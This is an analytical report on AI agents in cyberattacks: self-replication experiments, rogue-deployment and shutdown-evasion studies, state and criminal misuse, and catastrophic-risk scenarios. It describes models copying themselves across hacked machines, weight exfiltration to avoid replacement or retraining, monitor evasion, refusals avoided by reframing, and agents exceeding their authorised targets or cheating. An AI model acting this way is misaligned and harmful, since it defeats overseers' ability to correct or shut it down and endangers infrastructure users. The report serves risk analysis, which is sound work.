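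The older models could break in but struggled to produce a working copy on the target. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the files in only eight and got a copy working in two. Opus 4.5 transferred the files in 32 of 37 runs but then usually failed to get the model working. Most of the rise in the success rate from 6% to 81% came from improvements in moving very large files and setting up software, which companies also pay agents to do.

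GPT-5.4 refused the task in 46 of Palisade's 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only about 15% of all 82. But refusals were a weak barrier because they were inconsistent and the researchers could often avoid them by presenting the task differently. Anyone with an open-weight model can also retrain it to stop refusing.

Palisade then tested whether a copy could make further copies. The researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The agent broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. Each target had a different flaw, and no person intervened after the first prompt. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers ended the test at the fourth machine, although the last copy was working and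 could have continued.

This demonstration gives no success rate. Palisade measured success rates along a chain with the larger Qwen3.5-122B. Again excluding refusals, the model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. Each stage had different targets, so it's unclear whether the rates fell because the copies were worse than the original or because the later targets were harder.

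All the targets were easy. Each had no defences and one simple flaw, which gave an unusually direct path to control of the whole machine. Each also had the expensive processors that a language model needs, and the prompt told the agent where to find the target. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. However, the models in the table are no longer the best available, and newer ones would probably do better on the same targets.

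### When copies would multiply

A chain of three copies does not show that agents could spread widely. The following calculation is an illustration, with simplifying assumptions that no real network would meet. Suppose a copy reaches m suitable machines before somebody removes it and succeeds on each with probability p. On average it leaves R new copies, where

R = m × p

The number of copies tends to grow only if R exceeds 1. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for infections.

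At p = 0.33, the rate for Qwen3.6-27B, each copy has to reach more than 3 machines for the population to grow, since 3 gives R = 0.99. At p = 0.06, the rate against Palisade's third target, each copy has to reach about 17. If each copy reaches 5 machines at p = 0.33, R is 1.65, and one copy becomes about 150 on average after ten rounds, though the first copy's line still has a 23% chance of dying out. If each copy reaches only 2 machines, R is 0.66, and a population of 100 shrinks to about 2 in ten rounds.

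Scarce hardware keeps m low. The worms of 2017 could run on ordinary office computers, but Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two data-centre processors. If a copy could find 10,000 vulnerable machines but only one in 5,000 had suitable processors, it would have two targets. Smaller models relax this limit. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one data-centre processor, and Air and colleagues expect models of its size to run on the best consumer hardware.

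Defenders also reduce m by removing a copy before it has reached many machines. In Palisade's experiments, copying took 30 to 60 minutes. If the owner isolates an infected machine within two hours, the copy has time for two to four attempts, one after another, which at p = 0.33 puts R between 0.66 and 1.32. But Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, which is enough time for 240 to 480 attempts. At a typical company, a copy would therefore run out of suitable machines long before it was detected.

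Patching lowers p because it may remove the flaw an agent would have used. If updates halve p from 0.33 to 0.165, a copy needs more than 6 machines instead of more than 3. Software makers are now issuing fixes at a record rate. The head of the NCSC, quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), noted that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. As of November 2026, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks.

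A fix protects only the machines whose owners install it, though, and an agent that finds one flaw closed can look for another. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If he is right, better defensive tools may take some time to lower m and p on real networks.

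The 81% figure applies only to the first round of copying, in which Opus 4.6 installs Qwen3.5-122B. Further spread depends on Qwen's own success rate, which was 19%. If Opus reached 5 machines, it would leave about 4 copies of Qwen. If each of those copies also reached 5 machines, R would be 0.95 and the population would slowly shrink.

Even if R averaged below 1 across the internet, copies could still multiply among neglected networks. Those networks might stop almost no copies, while well-run ones stop nearly all of them and bring the average down.

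### Surviving an effort to remove it

The best-known version of this worry is METR's 2024 rogue replication model, in which agents outside anyone's control obtain money and computing power, use these to run more copies of themselves, and evade attempts to shut them down. Unlike in the growth example, the agents would not have to break into every machine they use, because they could rent machines.

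Renting a machine is fairly cheap. Air and colleagues put the cost for the smaller Qwen models at $1–2 an hour, so a copy would have to earn $24–48 a day to pay for itself, and more to pay for another. It could try to earn the money honestly or through crime. Compared with a stolen machine, a rented one comes with the right processors and has no owner trying to get it back. But renting leaves a trail of payments, and the rental company can switch the machine off. How much this would help to stop an agent depends on whether the many rental companies check who their customers are.

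Later evidence has made parts of this scenario more plausible. A rogue agent would once have needed to steal a valuable model from a well-guarded company before it could spread. Palisade's results suggest that a model anyone can download can now copy itself between poorly defended machines. Its experiments also show that an agent can take over suitable machines instead of paying for them, at least when somebody points it to them.

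There is much less evidence on evading shutdown. Nobody tried to remove Palisade's copies or expel the agents from Zero Energy, so neither experiment tested persistence. The most relevant study is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examines "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' own agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. In its June progress report, METR (2026) added that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

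METR also expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and its assessment predates GPT-6 Astra, so the limit it found in March may be out of date. Still, a model can get much better at breaking in without getting much better at staying hidden. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%. One company's tests aren't conclusive, but they are a reason not to treat AISI's result as evidence of persistence.

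How hard an agent is to remove also depends on where its model runs. Most agents built on closed models send each request to the developer's servers, so the developer can stop them all by refusing to answer. An agent that stole a closed model's weights would escape this control, but it would need powerful hardware to run a very large model, which limits where it could hide. A state might, however, design a military agent to run across scattered machines. Nobody can centrally shut down every copy of an open-weight model, so defenders have to find each one or keep R below 1 until none are left. For now, agents built on open-weight models are less capable than the best ones built on closed models, which are easier to switch off.

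### Would an agent try?

Air and colleagues review several experiments in which agents tried to copy themselves, mostly in situations designed to tempt them. Zhang and colleagues (2025) put models under operational pressure and gave them access to a cluster of machines, and more than half of the models tried to copy themselves. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that some models tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took steps to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a comparison group.

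Without such triggers, the behaviour seems rare. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though the success rate it measured on self-replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The July 2026 intrusion fits this pattern, since those agents were seeking information about a test.

Air and colleagues give a reason to expect change. Developers train agents to pursue long tasks, and an agent is more likely to finish one if it keeps running and has plenty of computing power. It could therefore come to resist shutdown, or make a backup copy of itself, because doing so helps it finish the task. This argument is old and still mostly theoretical. It does not assume that agents value their own survival, so it could hold even if current models do not.

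Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried to measure ability and tendency together in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026). They scored 13 models separately on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and evasion of monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so a very low score on any one makes the combined score low. They also ran 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful aim while a monitor reviewed its actions. The combined scores correlated closely with the models' failure rates (0.84). Capability alone did not explain the differences in failure rates. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often because it was better at evading the monitor.

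The correlation is less impressive than it looks. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful aim and the monitor missed it, so a score based partly on capability and evasion was bound to predict failures to some extent. The simulated monitor also ran on GPT-4.1, which is much older than most of the models it monitored. The study still supports the useful point that two equally capable models can carry quite different risks. This difference matters much less when a person supplies the motive, because a criminal who wants an agent to spread only needs it to be capable of spreading.

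### Self-replication in company safety policies

As agents have become better at copying themselves, two leading developers have given the ability less weight in their policies. Air and colleagues trace the changes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties stricter safeguards to particular abilities, and autonomous replication was originally one of the triggers for the safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. In 2024 the second version of the policy made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 the third version removed it from the triggers for that level. OpenAI made a similar change in 2025, when the second version of its Preparedness Framework moved self-replication from the abilities OpenAI tracks to those it only researches, so the ability no longer affects whether OpenAI can release a model.

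A reasonable defence of this is that most of the work of copying a model is ordinary system administration, so any agent good enough to run a company's servers can probably do it. A threshold that every useful agent crosses does little to identify the dangerous ones. Breaking into well-secured systems is rarer and does more direct damage, and OpenAI's cyber threshold still covers it.

But the cyber threshold concerns hardened targets, and an agent can spread without defeating those. Palisade's agents copied models between machines that most human hackers could easily break into. GPT-5.4 managed it in a third of the runs it did not refuse, although OpenAI put the Critical level well above anything it had released by then. A model can therefore spread among neglected machines without reaching that level. Neither company's policy binds the developers of open-weight models, and the models that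 copied themselves in Palisade's experiment all came from Alibaba.

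## What happens when states or criminals deploy agents on purpose?

A person who sends an agent to attack somebody supplies the motive the agent may lack. Since 2025, spies, thieves and political activists have all used agents in attacks. In the best-documented cases, people chose the targets and agents did much of the work.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

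Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. This is a share of the labour, and it understates how much control the human operators kept. They picked the targets and made the main decisions: whether to go from studying a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. This makes the operators approvers on the five-level scale of autonomy, one level short of merely watching.

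Claude also made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The operators had lied to Claude about the purpose of the work, and its training to refuse harmful requests did not stop them. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) concludes that defenders can't rely on a model's own safeguards to prevent misuse. It also points out that the group was already highly capable. The campaign showed that an agent could save skilled hackers a great deal of labour, but not that it would enable beginners to carry out a similar attack.

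### Attacks since then

Later cases do involve less experienced people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports that the 2025 way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used AI at every stage of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. Another group, whose operators included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China, targeted about 50 organisations. Its agents kept searching for vulnerabilities while the operators were away, and one line of work found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A lone French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions,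 from a platform for political campaigns.

Criminals have gained speed as well. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, that broke into a software company and used its access to take data from about 200 of the company's customers, with agents doing nearly all the work. ITPro covered a separate case in which a criminal used agents to collect thousands of credentials in less than six hours.

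Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are not typical of misuse. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

The July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government is harder to classify. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* relays a Financial Times report that the attackers compromised at least 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. TechRadar calls the attack fully autonomous and says it ran for four days on eight open-source models. But Taiwan's digital ministry, which investigated the attack, found that the hackers combined manual work with help from agents, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The ministry's account is probably safer to rely on. Dream, the Israeli company that detected the intrusion, found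 internal messages in simplified Chinese but did not name a group.

In October 2026, a China-linked group known as Vapor Panda used agents to target more than 200 organisations in 14 countries within 11 days, according to research by the security company CrowdStrike reported in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026). The group may have broken into far fewer of them.

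The case closest to full autonomy came in November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an operation against French media, entertainment and education websites. Google believes no person took part in any stage of the intrusion. People still built and deployed the system. Google inferred from comments in the code that the attackers spoke Russian, but did not name a group or a state.

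Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. The count doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI to find the zero-days. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes one attacker who probably did, and who planned a large attack that Google may have prevented.

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI models or security products. These companies see attacks that nobody else can, but they also gain from publicity about those attacks. The Taiwanese ministry's correction is a reason to treat the phrase "fully autonomous" with some caution when a company is the only source.

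### Dubber and Lazar's argument

All these attackers wanted something from their agents, and as far as anyone has reported the agents stayed under their control. Dubber and Lazar argued in 2025 that this might not last once states build military AI cyber agents (MAICAs). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI tools already serve nearly every stage of a cyberattack, so a fully autonomous agent is mostly a matter of joining them together.
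2. States have reasons to build such agents, to aim them at the services that keep a society running, and to field them before testing them fully.
3. Once an agent has spread copies of itself over many networks, nobody can remove it by acting at a single point.
4. A state that deploys such an agent deliberately may therefore be unable to stop it if something goes wrong.

Dubber and Lazar divide an attack into seven stages, using a model from the arms company Lockheed Martin. An attacker studies the target, prepares a tool, delivers it, gains entry, secures lasting access, sets up a channel for commands, and carries out the mission. They found existing AI tools for every stage except the last, where an attacker has to decide what to do inside an unfamiliar and messy network. They thought a planning program could fill that gap by directing the other tools. In their example, a state tells an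 agent to disrupt another country's election, and the agent itself chooses which week to strike.

There is now strong evidence that AI is useful across the stages of an attack. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that these users had applied AI to the full range of attack tactics. Most of the accounts (67.3%) had used it for help with building tools. Different accounts using AI for different stages is weaker evidence than one agent completing them all, but the attack on the French websites and the Zero Energy tests now provide some evidence of the latter.

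### Why states might build them, and the cyber dead hand

States already use cyberattacks to threaten one another's electricity, fuel and water supplies, because disrupting civilian life puts pressure on a government. Dubber and Lazar expect military agents to have the same targets. Such an agent may be built to shut systems down, whereas a criminal who steals data for ransom usually wants the victim to stay in business.

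They also describe a "cyber dead hand". The term "dead hand" comes from Cold War discussions of systems that would launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack killed a country's leaders. In the cyber version, an agent would attack the enemy without an order if its own government were destroyed or cut off from cyberspace. An enemy could then not escape retaliation by striking the leadership first. Most small states can't afford a nuclear deterrent, but software is cheap, so a small state might see a dead hand as its only option for strategic deterrence.

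A dead hand has serious problems even for the state that owns it. It must work when its owner can't reach it, which means the owner can't correct its mistakes either. If an earthquake cut an island state's undersea cables, for example, the agent could mistake the outage for the start of a war, and the same outage could prevent the state from correcting it.

Deterrence also requires the enemy to believe that the system exists and works. Dubber and Lazar note, in discussing arms control, that revealing a vulnerability destroys its value because the other side can fix it. A state that proves its dead hand works would likewise give away part of it, but keeping it secret would deter nobody. Even a secret one would become less effective as software makers fix flaws, unless the agent keeps finding new ones by itself, which means giving it still more autonomy. These problems make a dead hand a poor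 choice, though a government that fears for its survival might build one regardless.

The documented campaigns only partly support the claim about targets. Most stole information, and a spy normally wants the victim's systems to keep running. The attackers in Taiwan did reach energy companies, but that access can serve espionage as well as sabotage. Around the start of November 2026, hackers tampered with refrigeration at dozens of European grocery shops in one night and also affected French blood banks. Some experts suspected Russia, but Sabin found no clear evidence that the attackers had used AI. There is good evidence that states use agents and some evidence that they sabotage civilian services, but nobody has yet publicly documented a state using agents for such sabotage.

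The claim that states will rush to deploy agents looks stronger. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* notes that the Chinese group in 2025 used an American company's product even though doing so risked exposure. In March 2026 the White House promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defence and disruption. In June, press reports suggested that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to use its Mythos model in offensive operations, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. These examples show competition that would push a state to field an agent before it was ready, but they don't prove that any state has done so.

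### Could an owner really lose such an agent?

Anthropic ended several of the campaigns above, or at least their use of its models, by banning accounts. A state that wanted a dependable weapon would avoid this weakness by running its own model or an open-weight one, as the attackers in Taiwan reportedly did. Dubber and Lazar add that a state could design the agent to store copies of its data in several places, so that the rest of the network would repair itself when defenders took some machines offline.

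No public case comes close to this. Palisade's copies faced no defenders, and none of the campaigns described above involved agents that replicated and kept operating after their operators had left.

The argument also has a gap between its third and fourth steps. Dubber and Lazar explain why an agent would be hard to remove, but say much less about why it would stop obeying its owner. An agent with copies in 40 countries is still under control if all of them stop when told to. They mention a deployment gone wrong and an escape during development, but say little about what would cause either. This was a large omission when they wrote, but the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face has made it smaller, because agents there knowingly went beyond their authorised target to complete a task. A military agent whose task is to keep an enemy's network down might treat an order to stop as another obstacle,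 although nobody has tested that.

### Too fragile, or too large to hide?

Dubber and Lazar answer two technical objections. (They also reject an international ban as a solution, a question that belongs with the conditions for deployment.)

Dubber and Lazar answer a possible objection that a fully autonomous agent would break down without human help, because models mishandle unusual inputs and a wartime enemy would supply misleading ones on purpose. They point out that messages on computer networks are well labelled and that the simple worms of 2017 succeeded.

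Later results favour their side. Claude's false reports were a handicap in 2025, but a year later the Astra models took control of AISI's hardest network, and the agents in Taiwan reportedly changed tactics when something blocked them. Attackers also lose little when an attempt fails, so one who can try hundreds of times doesn't need a reliable tool. After developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them did not work and that AI had probably written them.

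But this helps criminals more than it helps armies. Criminals lose little when an attempt fails, while a military operation may get only one chance before the enemy notices. Zero Energy had no defenders feeding the agents false information, so it did not test the part of the objection about deception.

The fragility of agents also offers little reassurance, because one of the failures critics predict is that an agent will mistake harmless traffic for a target. Such an agent would be a bad weapon, but the owner of the harmless system would be no safer.

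One objection is that models are so large that the traffic from copying them would reveal where the copies are. Dubber and Lazar reply that defenders have missed huge data thefts, such as the one at Anthem, and that an agent could limit full copies to the few machines suited to them. The evidence on whether agents can avoid detection is mixed. Google's researchers found that automated attack tools give up stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces, but the Russian-linked group used agents to revise its tools whenever security products began to detect them.

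Being noticed matters less in a short attack. If a criminal can take thousands of credentials in six hours, an alarm the next day comes too late. A dead hand, however, would have to stay hidden for months or years. The objection is therefore much weaker than it was for quick raids, but it still mostly holds for the long-lived agents that worry Dubber and Lazar.

They were candid about the limits of their own case in 2025, and some of those limits have since moved:

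- They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military agent. That is still so for militaries, but Google has now reported an end-to-end automated attack by hackers.
- They called a reliable planning program a possibility and not yet a fact. The Astra models, given one goal and no human help, have made this doubt much weaker.
- They warned that success in narrow hacking contests says little about real networks. Zero Energy is more realistic than a contest and the French attack was real, but neither involved a well-defended target with alert staff.
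- They expected delays to hamper a model split across distant machines. This matters less now that a capable model fits on one machine, because an agent can spread as whole copies.

### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

A 2026 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covers similar ground but gives more detail on how an owner might lose control. Just Security published the researchers' summary of it. The study examines "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" (HACCAs), which can run whole cyber campaigns at the level of sophisticated criminal groups or intelligence agencies. A HACCA must at least be able to carry out operations that now take a team of experienced hackers several months and about a million dollars. One example is the theft of millions of security-clearance files from the US Office of Personnel Management, which Chinese intelligence completed in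 2015 after months inside federal networks.

A HACCA must be skilled at breaking into systems and also able to keep itself going by finding computing power and money, coordinating its copies, and avoiding shutdown. A criminal gang could own one, whereas a MAICA is military by definition. None of the agents in the cases above clearly qualifies as a HACCA. The attack on the French websites was autonomous enough, but there is no sign that it could have sustained a quiet campaign for months against a strong defender.

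The study describes three routes to loss of control:

- Misalignment: for example, an agent meant to disrupt a foreign military network spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals.
- Exploitation by an adversary: the enemy takes over the agent's commands and turns it against its owner.
- Failures among many agents: each agent works as designed, but together they cause damage that nobody planned, such as outages across the networks of allied countries.

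Just Security argued in August 2026 that the summer's intrusions showed the first and last of these are already happening. The intrusions support this for misalignment, but less clearly for harm that arises only when agents are combined, because OpenAI's agents encouraged one another but each was already inclined to cheat. There is also some evidence of exploitation. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who got an AI company's automated testing system to hand over its credentials, though taking command of a state's agent would presumably be harder.

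To become a lasting threat, an agent that escapes control must sustain itself, keep pursuing the same aims as it changes, and resist an owner who knows how it was built and may have installed an off switch. According to the study, early HACCAs are unlikely to manage this, and even later ones might end up as a permanent nuisance that steady pressure keeps in check. The study considers agents that learn to improve themselves while at large a greater concern. It also notes that the skills that make such an agent useful against an enemy's defences are the ones it would need to resist its owner.

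The study suggested that HACCAs might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. It assumed that agents would need to complete tasks that take a person a month (about 192 working hours), and that the length of task they could manage would double every seven or eight months. Progress in software work already looks faster than that. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's reported 40-hour horizon, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, an agent would reach 192 hours in about eight months. However, the study warns that the date depends on whichever necessary skill develops most slowly, and in Irregular's tests the ability to evade detection had barely improved.

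### How agents could start a war between states

Rival states have hacked one another for decades with little serious escalation. Even when Russia released NotPetya, no government treated it as a reason for war. According to the study, states hold back because war would harm them far more than a cyberattack does and because they can talk before an incident grows. People have also run these operations and could call them off. The authors don't expect HACCAs to make leaders more willing to choose war.

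One concern is an accidental nuclear crisis. Some of the satellites and networks that carry nuclear warnings and orders also carry ordinary military traffic. Suppose that during a tense week one state sends an agent to disrupt another's troop movements, and the agent spreads to a network that also serves the other state's missile warning system. The second state finds the agent there and cannot tell whether the intrusion was deliberate. It may conclude that its enemy is trying to disable the warning system before a first strike. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, so a government that believes an attack is coming has very little time to find out whether it is right.

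Agents would add to this danger by making operations against military systems cheaper, which would probably lead states to attempt more of them, and by failing in ways their owners understand less well. Attacks on banks or hospitals are less of a concern in the study because they leave time for diplomacy. The study also argues that a state prepared to wreck another's power grid has probably already accepted the risk of war.

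This account is plausible, but it is based on how the systems connect, not on any past case. Senior US commanders have judged the cyber threat to their current nuclear command systems "fairly minimal", largely because those systems are old and have few outside connections. According to the study, however, modernisation is adding connections. The danger therefore grows over time, which gives governments a chance to keep the most sensitive networks separate.

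A crisis could also start if a government mistakenly blamed a rival state for a criminal gang's runaway agent. Criminals have less reason than states to avoid military systems, and they know less about which ones matter.

A state operation can also be mistaken for a criminal one. In August 2026 a US presidential memorandum ordered a programme that lets private companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal oversight. Just Security explains that officials are to presume a group is independent of any foreign government unless intelligence agencies can clearly show a connection. The memorandum prohibits operations likely to kill people or count as a use of force, but it does not exclude AI agents. Google could not say who was behind the attack on the French websites. With so little evidence, an American company could send an agent after a supposed criminal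 gang and hit a foreign intelligence service.

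## Could harm in cyberspace become a global catastrophe or threaten human survival?

No one has reported a death caused by an AI agent's intrusion into a computer system. Such an intrusion could plausibly lead to a global catastrophe in three ways. Agents could shut down services that people need to stay alive, such as power and water. They could exploit one flaw in software that millions of organisations share. Or agents that nobody controls could slowly gather money, computing power and influence. Parts of each scenario have already happened, mostly with people in charge, but the last steps are still conjecture.

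### The worms of 2017

WannaCry and NotPetya show how much damage self-spreading software can do without any intelligence. In May 2017, WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, according to Britain's National Audit Office. Ghafur and colleagues later compared hospital records and found that admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6%, with no difference in deaths.

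NotPetya followed in June. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread through the internal networks of multinational companies that did business there, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion, while estimates for WannaCry run from $4 billion to $8 billion. Dubber and Lazar's figure of more than $14 billion for both attacks matches the low end of the combined estimates. All these numbers are rough because they mix repair costs with lost business. Even the high end, $18 billion, was only about 0.02% of world output that year.

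Both worms had weaknesses that limited the damage. WannaCry contained an off switch, which a British researcher triggered by accident within hours. Microsoft had also released a fix two months earlier for the flaw WannaCry used, so up-to-date machines were safe. NotPetya had no such switch, but it wrecked the machines it reached, so it lost access to them. It also couldn't identify the machines whose loss would do the most harm.

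An adaptive agent would escape some of these limits. It could look for another flaw if one had been patched, choose its targets, and wait before doing any damage. But it couldn't reach offline backups, and it would need much scarcer hardware than a worm. If it destroyed machines as indiscriminately as NotPetya did, it might also destroy the ones it was running on.

### Power, water, hospitals and payments

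To cause mass deaths by attacking essential services, an agent would have to get into the companies that run them, reach the equipment, make it fail, and keep it down for a long time in many places.

Hackers commonly break into critical infrastructure. In a joint advisory, CISA (2025) described a "deliberate and sustained campaign" by Chinese state hackers to gain long-term access to it. An August 2026 advisory listed in NSA's *News & Highlights* warned of an active threat to a series of Siemens controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. Neither announcement mentions AI. The closest AI agents have come to such systems was in Taiwan, where hackers using them reached the networks of energy companies.

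Human attackers have also disrupted services. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2024, a ransomware attack on a London blood-testing company delayed results, and a hospital found that the delay had contributed to a patient's death. No agent is publicly known to have caused either kind of harm by itself.

No cyberattack has kept essential services down across a whole country for weeks. When one cut power in Ukraine, engineers restored it within about six hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. Hospitals can run on generators for a few days, and shops hold a few days' food, so a six-hour power cut is mostly a nuisance, but one lasting six weeks could kill very large numbers of people.

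Nobody has done this partly because it takes a lot of skilled work to study each power or water company's particular mix of equipment. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that this shortage of labour has protected most organisations for more than a decade, because attackers had to choose between tailored attacks on a few valuable targets and crude attacks on thousands. Agents remove that choice because they can tailor an attack to each victim at little extra cost. The researchers also note that some infrastructure relies on barely maintained components, and predict that attackers will use these to reach more sensitive systems faster than people can respond.

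The argument about cost is convincing, but cascading failure is still only a prediction. The attacker in the paper wants money, so mass deaths would require an attacker with a different aim, such as a state at war, or an agent that disregards the consequences of its task. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that hospitals and water plants had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). This warning was also a forecast, and some of the companies that signed it sell the defences they recommend.

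### One flaw in software that everyone uses

An attacker can hit thousands of organisations without studying each one if they all run the same faulty program. The clearest recent case is PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known. In October 2026, its developers fixed two flaws that could have let outsiders take control of a website's server.

The flaws were more than a decade old. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers had found the underlying bugs in 2024 but left them alone because nobody could exploit them. The security company Calif then used AI to help work out how to exploit them. According to ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026), OpenAI led a two-month effort to prepare a response, but details leaked before the planned announcement. Arghire (2026),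 in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that attackers made their first attempts four days before the fixes came out, and mass activity began shortly afterwards.

The FBI advised website operators to go offline if they couldn't update immediately, and Japan's government took parts of some of its sites offline. Some attacks succeeded. In one, a suspected China-linked attacker used AI to help take over 25 servers and reach a network affiliated with the US government (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*, 2026). But Whittaker judges that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacks, and Scribner's *Black October* (2026) found that organisations had so far avoided massive real-world harm from that month's attacks.

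AI has helped to find a flaw in software that most websites use, and attackers have exploited it on a limited scale. It is still conjecture that an agent could exploit such a flaw everywhere before anyone can respond. The outcome in October depended partly on who found the flaw first, and defenders can't count on always being first. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers had to fix seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left over from an incomplete fix in October.

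Shared software is dangerous because systems that depend on it tend to fail together. Suppose a region has five hospitals, and each has a 1% chance of losing its computers in any given week. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five go down in the same week is one in 10 billion (0.01⁵). If all five depend on one program and fail only when it does, the chance is one in 100. An average of 0.05 hospitals fail per week in both cases, so the difference would be hard to see in a normal year's records. But when all five fail together, patients can't go to another hospital in the region, as they could if only one had failed.

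### The outages of November 2026

Large systems also fail together without any attacker. In one week of November 2026, a series of outages hit some of the best-known organisations in the United States. The table is based on *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026).

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
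|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email and workplace tools worldwide | Partly a hidden defect in a network fix |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights nationwide, for more than four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments, which were delayed | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple | The App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
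| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | Maintenance, according to the agency; security fixes, according to the director of national intelligence |

The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft specifically ruled out AI agents. Conspiracy theories spread on social media, and the outages set off a wave of panic buying, according to *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026).

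AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA's outage. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems had not come back up after staff installed fixes for the PHP flaws, which AI had helped find. If he is right, hurried repair work caused the outage, and blaming a rogue agent would have misled investigators. A real attack on an unclassified CIA system came to light the following week, but it was not clear who was responsible, so it isn't evidence of a rogue agent either.

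The nationwide halt to flights was the longest in 25 years, but flights resumed the same day. Recovery from an attack could be slower, because an attacker would try to stop the repairs, which nobody did during these outages.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

Organisations that share no software may still depend on the same cryptographic methods. Banks, hospitals and power companies rely on a small number of these methods to keep data secret and to prove that a message or software update is genuine. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of these methods while testing unreleased models.

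The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. With PHP, developers could fix one program and distribute the fix, but a weak cryptographic method has to be replaced everywhere it is used, which may include old equipment that is hard to update. The US government's post-quantum standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, can serve as replacements because they use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. Both companies had planned to finish switching to them several years from now, but they have moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

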